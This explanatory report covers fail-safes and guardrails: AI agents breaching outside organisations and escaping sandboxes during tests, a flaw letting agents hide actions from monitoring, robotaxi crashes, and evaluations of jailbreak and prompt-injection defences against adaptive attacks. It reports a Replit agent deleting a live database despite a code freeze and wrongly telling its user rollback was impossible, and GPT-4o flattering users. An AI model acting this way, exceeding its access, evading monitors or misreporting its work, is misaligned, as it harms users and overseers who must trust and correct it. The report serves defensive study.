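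### Misconfigured tests and late discoveries

Anthropic traced its incidents to a different kind of failure, misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

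When an operator leaves out a barrier by mistake, the weakness is in the operator's checks rather than the barrier, as it is when a filter is switched off. A stronger sandbox would do little to prevent this mistake if the operator can misconfigure it too, but a simple check that the agent cannot reach outside systems might prevent it.

These breaches also took a long time to be discovered. The earliest took about three months, whereas Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in about two days. In the Australian Medicare portal case, an agent gained access in June 2026, but its developer learned of this only in August and the government in September. A fail-safe that depends on someone noticing the problem could not have limited the harm during those months.

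In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both measures lower the risk of another breach while they last, but once the work resumes, safety again depends on whether the new setup is correct.

OpenAI also had a misconfiguration in September, after it had begun the improvements described above. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident, and it paused training of its most capable models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably in error for 20 September, the date given by the Press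 Trust of India. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* also supports the later date, since an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun around 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, barred internet access for the training of its most advanced models, and announced on 23 October that it had resumed work.

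The exercise was a much better test than waiting for the next incident, because OpenAI knew that the defences had to act and could observe the result. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no way out that was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring. Routes that are harder to use, or that the monitoring would detect, may still exist, and the detectable ones are safe only if somebody responds to the warning in time.

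On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed that they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as a result of a wider review of its models' activity.

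## Do fail-safe measures limit harm once something has gone wrong?

Fail-safe measures can prevent most of the damage from a failure, but in several well-documented cases they acted too late, and in one the fail-safe made an injury worse. A fail-safe works only if someone or something detects the failure, there is a less harmful state to move to, and there is enough time to get there. Self-driving cars provide some of the best evidence because investigators have reconstructed their crashes to a fraction of a second.

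### How the main mechanisms work

The simplest fail-safe is to withhold an output. A program that labels medical scans can calculate the probability p that its label is correct. If a wrong label costs C₁ and a missing label costs C₀, the program should withhold the label whenever

(1 − p) × C₁ > C₀.

If a wrong label does 50 times as much harm as a missing one, the program should withhold every label that is less than 98% likely to be correct. This rule depends on accurate probability estimates. If an attacker tampers with a scan so that the program assigns a 99.9% probability to a wrong label, the fail-safe won't withhold it.

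In a handover, the system raises an alarm, then a person works out what is happening, takes the controls and corrects the fault. Each step takes time, so the alarm is useless if it comes just before the harm.

To stop safely, a vehicle has to choose a place, check that its path is clear, drive there and halt. The self-driving industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal.

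An operator shuts a system down by ending the program or cancelling the accounts and keys it acts through. The operator has to find every running copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do after the Hugging Face breach.

A rollback replaces a faulty version or damaged data with an earlier copy. It repairs the system but doesn't undo what the system has already done to other people. If the shop's assistant has paid a false refund, restoring the assistant doesn't recover the money.

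| Mechanism | What somebody or something must detect | The safe state | When the switch must happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding an output | That the output is doubtful | No answer, if that is better than a wrong one | Before anyone acts on the output |
| Handover | That the system needs help | Control by an attentive person with working controls | Early enough for the person to understand and act |
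| Safe stop | The fault and everything around the vehicle | A place where a stopped vehicle endangers nobody | Before a collision, but not before checking the path |
| Shutdown | The fault and every running copy | An inactive system that others can do without | Before the next harmful action |
| Rollback | That the new version or data is bad | An intact earlier copy that the failure can't reach | Before the effects spread outside the system |

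### Restricted brakes in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, shows that the car had three possible fail-safes. Uber had restricted its own emergency braking and switched off the manufacturer's, and the human operator was looking down.

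The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software switched its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". After each change it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing, and the car continued at almost the same speed. The changing labels were a sign that its classification was unreliable. Uber could have programmed the car to slow down until the label settled, though this would have caused some unnecessary slowing.

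In the Tempe crash, the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, because a false detection could make the car brake violently. The operator received no warning during that second. Afterwards, the car would brake fully, within Uber's limits, only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would slow gradually and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

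The rule for unavoidable crashes is hard to defend, since a slower impact is less likely to kill. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. Uber allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², but braking could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking within those limits without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. If braking could also have increased by 20 m/s² each second, as Uber later allowed, the impact would have been at 20 to 25 mph.

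The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash. Uber had switched it off during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by the British group Thatcham Research supports the finding. A standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

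Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph. It removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when that could only make a crash less severe, and kept Volvo's system on. Uber changed the frequency of its own radars to stop the interference between them and Volvo's system, so the two systems were not fundamentally incompatible.

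### Why a person who rarely intervenes is a weak fallback

The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash. The operator in Tempe spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

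Uber banned phones at the wheel, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the rule, even though managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. This suggests the problem went beyond one careless employee. The operator in Tempe had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times and had never received a reprimand. The NTSB attributes her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that normally works.

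Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured this effect in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), one of the studies the NTSB cites. In 30-minute simulated flights, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system caught substantially fewer of the missed faults than those with the alternating one. When volunteers only had to monitor the system, they caught the faults efficiently whether its reliability was constant or alternating.

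So people monitor badly when a machine behaves consistently and they have other work to do. Uber's operators were in a similar position. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, who had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. The laboratory volunteers could not hurt anyone, which may have made them less careful than a real operator, but they also encountered faults far more often than operators encounter emergencies on the road. The NTSB cites other research in which people detected failures less well when failures were rare, so operators may get worse at catching failures as cars become more reliable.

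After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The NTSB concludes that this "begins to address" the problem. The chime can bring an operator's eyes back to the road, but the operator still has to understand the situation and react in time.

### A safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over to a safer place. Koopman reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

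| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly recorded a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stopped with the woman underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that the taxi was already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected a spinning wheel and began to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

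The taxi was already in the safest state available when it first stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision, didn't detect the woman underneath, and began a pull-over manoeuvre that put the taxi in a worse state. The manoeuvre also started too quickly, because the taxi waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, while remote staff could see and hear what had happened within seconds.

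A different fail-safe limited the damage by slowing the taxi to a stop. The software was designed to do this if the taxi could no longer move accurately, and the spinning wheel triggered it even though the software still had not recognised that someone was trapped. Without this fail-safe, the taxi might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had drawn intense criticism for blocking traffic. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. Waiting would block the road for longer, but that is much less harmful than driving with a person under the car.

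Cruise also declined to take its whole fleet off the road, the broadest fail-safe it had. Its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise said one reason was that it had not told the DMV about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, and the loss of its permit eventually led it to cease operations, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) recounts.

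### When stopping is the problem

A car that stops and waits can also cause harm, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire left about a third of the city without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that they can proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog developed, and some stood in the junctions while they waited.

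Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid robotaxi rides, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how many cars were waiting for confirmation. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest by hand, which is consistent with the figure of more than 60 cars that city officials gave at a hearing in March, as reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

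Confirmation from a person is a sensible fail-safe for one confused car, but it can fail when hundreds of cars need it at the same time. If requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, then after t minutes

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × t.

Suppose 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next car has to wait five minutes for an answer. This invented example shows why a system can keep working through many small power cuts and then break down in a large one. Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff may have to free particular cars first instead of treating each one separately.

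The number of emergency vehicles affected is uncertain. Waymo told the commission on 9 January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, the company said it knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves, but that count leaves out emergency vehicles delayed by cars that responders did not move. At the March hearing, city officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, says that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. That would be the most serious documented delay, but the account is second-hand.

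Waymo suspended its whole service at about 5:55 p.m., almost an hour after requests began to markedly exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m. The suspension did not clear the streets at once, because cars that had to park or return to a depot still had to drive through the blacked-out area. A car stopped in the middle of a junction has to move before it can safely switch off. The power cut had also affected some of Waymo's own facilities.

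### What operators and regulators changed after the power cut

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests. According to Wang, the company's director of product management said at the hearing that cars in a regional power cut no longer need to ask remote staff about dark lights. This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check, so the cars have to judge the junctions correctly by themselves. Their record on 20 December is encouraging, though Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings they made without help.

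An earthquake or a flood could still create a different kind of backlog. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman, quoted in the same article, wants companies to prove that their cars can handle an earthquake.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order autonomous vehicles to leave an emergency zone. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies must give access to manual override systems, meet standards for remote staff, and report when vehicles become immobilised.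 The manual override may matter more to a fire crew blocked by a robotaxi, because the company could answer the call within 30 seconds and still take longer to move the car.

CDLLife, a trucking news site, reports that the DMV can now also limit how many vehicles a company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. The regulator suspended Cruise's whole fleet, but it can now impose partial limits like these instead. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that Waymo had to leave the state's freeways. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

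The next day, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere. Far more cars were stranded in the city in December, but the events were too different for the comparison to show how much responding earlier helped. Reducing the fleet early does let cars drive to a depot while the roads are still passable.

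### Rolling back a database

Rollback works best when all the damage is inside the system and an untouched copy exists. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Kumar and colleagues note that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make changes. The instructions were a weak defence because the agent was still able to delete the data.

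The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the platform and described the incident on social media. The agent told him that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. After a failure, an operator should therefore check the backups directly instead of relying on the system that failed.

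Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the company kept backups. He said it was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a program could no longer delete real customers' data. This separation is a defence, and backups are still necessary. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the data, so an operator also needs at least one copy that the agent has no permission to change.

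Even a good backup can't restore data added after it was made. If a shop copies its orders every midnight and an agent deletes them at 5 p.m., restoring the last copy loses 17 hours of orders. More frequent copies reduce the loss, but the shop also has to keep older ones, because if an agent corrupts the data slowly and nobody notices for a week, every copy from that week may contain errors.

### Rolling back a language model

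In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and could encourage their anger or impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's timeline in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy quickly. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours.

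Combining the two steps was sensible because a company can introduce new instructions much faster than a different model. OpenAI spread the full rollback over a day to keep the service stable. It had a safe state to return to because the previous version was available and its behaviour was familiar.

OpenAI took longer to detect the model's sycophancy than to roll back the update. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and none of the tests for approving a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and learned of the problem from its users over the following days. If the company had waited because of the testers' doubts, it would not have needed the rollback.

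The rollback also couldn't reverse any decision a user had already made because the model praised the idea, such as quitting a job or stopping medicine. OpenAI's timeline shows how quickly the company replaced the model, but not how many people acted on the faulty version's advice.

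## How well do guardrails hold when attackers adapt to them?

Many guardrails stop almost every attack in a fixed set of old attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to them. The best commercial guardrails hold up much better, but none is known to be unbreakable. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's red team has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. Controlled tests are valuable because testers can count the failed attacks, which incident records almost never include.

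### How testers measure a guardrail

Testers send a protected model a list of harmful requests, such as how to make a particular poison, either plainly or as part of an attack. If an answer gets past the filters, a judge decides whether it is harmful, and only harmful answers count towards the attack success rate.

Some researchers report only the share of attacks that the filter flagged. The attacks it missed did not necessarily succeed, because the model may have refused some of them.

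Another language model often judges whether an attack succeeded, and its standard affects the result. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, language models listed the points that a detailed answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of those points as an answer from a model without safeguards. An answer just below that threshold counts as a success for the defence, although it might still help an attacker.

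The judges that score attacks also make mistakes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that an automated attacker could earn high scores without defeating the defence, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need the false positive rate:

false positive rate = harmless requests blocked / all harmless requests.

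Even a low false positive rate can be a nuisance because most requests are harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter blocks 90 of those. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter also blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, or about 11 for every harmful one it blocks. At 1%, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests.

A filter typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which it starts to block. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests. A comparison between two filters is therefore fair only if both block a similar share of ordinary traffic. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues set their filters to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

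### Old attacks that are new to the filter

A small test by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, shows how much the choice of attacks matters. They took 100 harmful requests in plain language and disguised each one in three ways without changing what it asked for. Llama Guard 8B, a widely used filter, blocked 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those in the first disguise, 20% in the second and 12% in the third.

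With 100 requests in each group, chance could move a figure by up to about ten percentage points, far too little to explain a fall from 72% to 12%. However, the test covered only the filter, and a model behind it might have refused many of the disguised requests or failed to understand them.

The disguises were published techniques that Llama Guard had not been trained on. Nobody had tailored them to the filter, so an attacker could have copied them without knowing anything about how it worked.

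In tests by Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026, *GuardrailAgent*), a later version, Llama Guard 4, detected every request in one of these disguises, while its predecessor had caught only 12%. The two teams used different requests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama Guard 4 detected just 54% of a set of jailbreaks collected from real use, so a filter can evidently detect one disguise reliably and remain weak against others.

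A fixed set of test attacks is easy to run, and anyone can repeat the test. But developers know the attacks in advance and may have trained on them or on similar ones, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack until it works.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team picked the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence. In most of the attacks, a program proposed an input, scored the protected system's response and used the score to propose a better input. The team also held a contest in which people did the same by hand.

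The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some defences add instructions that restate the model's real task, some train the model on known attacks, some are separate filters, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, one of the last kind, runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from an injected instruction.

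The table shows results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents encounter prompt injections. "Useful work" is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Useful work | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 73% | 21% | 95% |
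| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attack beat both in most scenarios. PIGuard held up best, yet it still failed in 71% of the scenarios, and the agent completed little more than half as much useful work with it as without it. A shop would be unlikely to accept that much lost work for a filter that fails so often.

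The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence. Any guardrail would therefore get a perfect score on this test, including one that did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded against the unprotected model in 75% of scenarios.

The gap between the last two columns reflects more than adaptation, because the fixed attack used one template while the adaptive attack had up to 800 tries per scenario. Tests of MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B isolate the effect of knowing the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy gave MELON only limited protection.

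Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent fix its plan before it reads any outside material, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. If the shop's assistant has already decided to look up one order and write a reply, an instruction in the customer's e-mail can't add a refund to the plan. This design works without recognising malicious text, but it makes agents noticeably less useful because it doesn't suit tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads, such as "do whatever my manager asks for in this e-mail". The 12 failures are strong evidence against defences that try to detect or resist malicious instructions, but little evidence for or against this alternative.

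### A public contest on agents

Participants beat all 40 challenges in a contest that offered $20,000 in prizes for prompt injections against AI agents. More than 500 people took part. The challenges covered ten models and five defences, and participants did not know whether a defence was present.

In each of 29 scenarios that both people and the automatic search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%, so the group's 100% success rate was due in large part to the number and variety of people in it.

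The contest also shows that how strong a defence looks depends on what the testers count. In one challenge with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and only 0.4% with it. Over 99% of attempts against MELON in that challenge failed, yet attackers beat every challenge in the contest, because the success rate of a typical attempt doesn't show what a motivated crowd can achieve.

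Some of the per-submission figures are strange. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to help the attacker, so the difference probably comes from who attempted which challenge and how often they resubmitted something that worked. This also makes MELON's large reduction less certain.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

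Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a more successful kind of filter. It covers only weapons of mass destruction, which is probably easier than detecting every kind of malicious instruction. The "constitution" lists what content is allowed, such as a recipe for mustard, and what is forbidden, such as a recipe for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many examples of both, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trains an input filter and an output filter on these examples.

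In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filters. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Anthropic also invited people to attack the system by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a set of harmful requests. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and none found a single method that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

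The improved version was tested in a public challenge in February 2025, in which 339 participants tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants obtained answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The automated judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculated that a corrected judge would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions, and it regraded the work of the two participants who had stopped just short of the last level.

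A count of one universal jailbreak makes the defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who needs only one answer, because a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight questions. Anthropic's graph shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also the number of participants Anthropic reports.

### The later version

Cunningham and colleagues found that these filters could miss a harmful exchange because the input filter checked only the request and the output filter checked only the answer, and each could look harmless on its own. They replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and answer together, and found that it worked well enough without a separate output filter.

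The exchange classifier was expensive to run, so the team added a cheap first check. In the final version, this is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer. If ψ is the list of those numbers, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where w and b are weights learned in training and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe costs almost nothing because it needs only one weighted sum. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

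The table compares the versions. A serious break is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 |
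| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The savings are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain than the table suggests. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average. If breaks occur at random, the chance of seeing no more than one is

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%.

So the final version could have had this result without being any more secure than the old one. The rules and rewards also changed between tests, and the attackers were not equally skilled. The final version is probably more secure, since it closes a known gap, but one break is too little data to measure the improvement.

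Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A report that no universal jailbreak was found therefore doesn't show that none exists. The same caution applies to the final version, which withstood about 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic itself says in its web summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

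In a month-long trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of these may have been harmful, so this figure is not exactly the false positive rate.

An attacker who gets past the filters may be left with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one jailbreak technique and 49% under another. The filters had therefore pushed attackers towards methods that reduce the model's accuracy. The researchers are worried by the difference between the two techniques, and expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

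### Comparing the models of 2026

In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI published a comparison of four leading models under the same attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the FAR.AI team broke known jailbreaks into components and recombined them automatically. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the team tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

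FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these fields, a lower bar than the one in Anthropic's public challenge. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and hundreds for the two weaker models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. An attacker using FAR.AI's tools could find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24.

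For the two stronger models, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. This is a statistical lower bound: if 1,000 random attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attempts would work, because a success rate that high would leave only about a 5% chance of 1,000 straight failures. An attacker would then need more than 300 attempts on average. The bound applies only to attackers who draw from the same pool of techniques, and FAR.AI stresses that a model without a universal jailbreak in this test "is not certified secure".

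Experts who adapt to a particular model have had more success. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that UK AISI's red team had got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. FAR.AI and UK AISI may have tested different OpenAI models. Their results would be compatible even if they had tested the same one, because FAR.AI mostly recombined known techniques, while UK AISI's team studies one system and changes its approach as it learns.

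UK AISI and FAR.AI both found large differences between developers. Computer Weekly reports that UK AISI could bypass every system it tested in some way, but that protection varied widely. FAR.AI says that defences already in use at other companies would address every weakness it found, so the immediate problem for the weaker models is that their developers have not adopted existing protections.

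### Retraining a guardrail after release

Filters become less effective over time because attackers find new ways to disguise their attacks after training ends. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains a commercial guardrail from the Chinese security company Sangfor, using the traffic the guardrail handles. Sangfor's staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours of work to deal with a new threat and could handle three or four a month.

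The system looks for traffic that differs from the guardrail's training data. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures the average distance to the ten most similar training examples. When at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, employees check whether they represent a new kind of harm. New jailbreak techniques are harder to detect automatically, so employees collect examples from customers, internal tests and published research.

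Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new type of harm, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to block the whole topic. If the new threat is requests for help with gambling, for instance, they include material that discourages gambling. The system concentrates on examples that the current guardrail gets wrong, retrains the guardrail and returns it to service.

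Handling a new threat now takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own figures, and several of the researchers work there.

The approach is valuable because it shortens the time during which a known attack works, but it still reacts to attacks that somebody has already found. The attackers in the first 30 conversations may already have got their answers. Nasr and colleagues showed that training on known attacks gives little protection against an attacker who adapts to the retrained system. Ming and colleagues tested their guardrail on the new threats it had learned to handle, which measures how well it can be repaired but not how well it would resist the next adaptive attack.

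Detecting what needs repair is also difficult. Yang and colleagues' AdaptiveGuard retrains itself when a request looks unusual, and it recognised unusual jailbreaks with a recall of 95.5%. Ming and colleagues object that harmful requests that look like ordinary traffic would never trigger the retraining. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent instead learns when its output check catches an attack that its input check missed. Starting with almost no knowledge, it improved from detecting 3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 examples. However, it cannot learn from attacks that both checks miss.

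### Do two filters fail on the same attacks?

Developers often use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. Suppose the shop has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through. Between these extremes, the share is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the share when failures are independent.

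The calculation also assumes that either filter can block an attack on its own. If the second filter examines only what the first one flags, an attack gets through when either misses it. Two independent filters that each catch 90% of attacks then catch only 81% together. To limit this problem, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their two-stage system to flag traffic very readily. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, although the whole system refused less than 0.04%.

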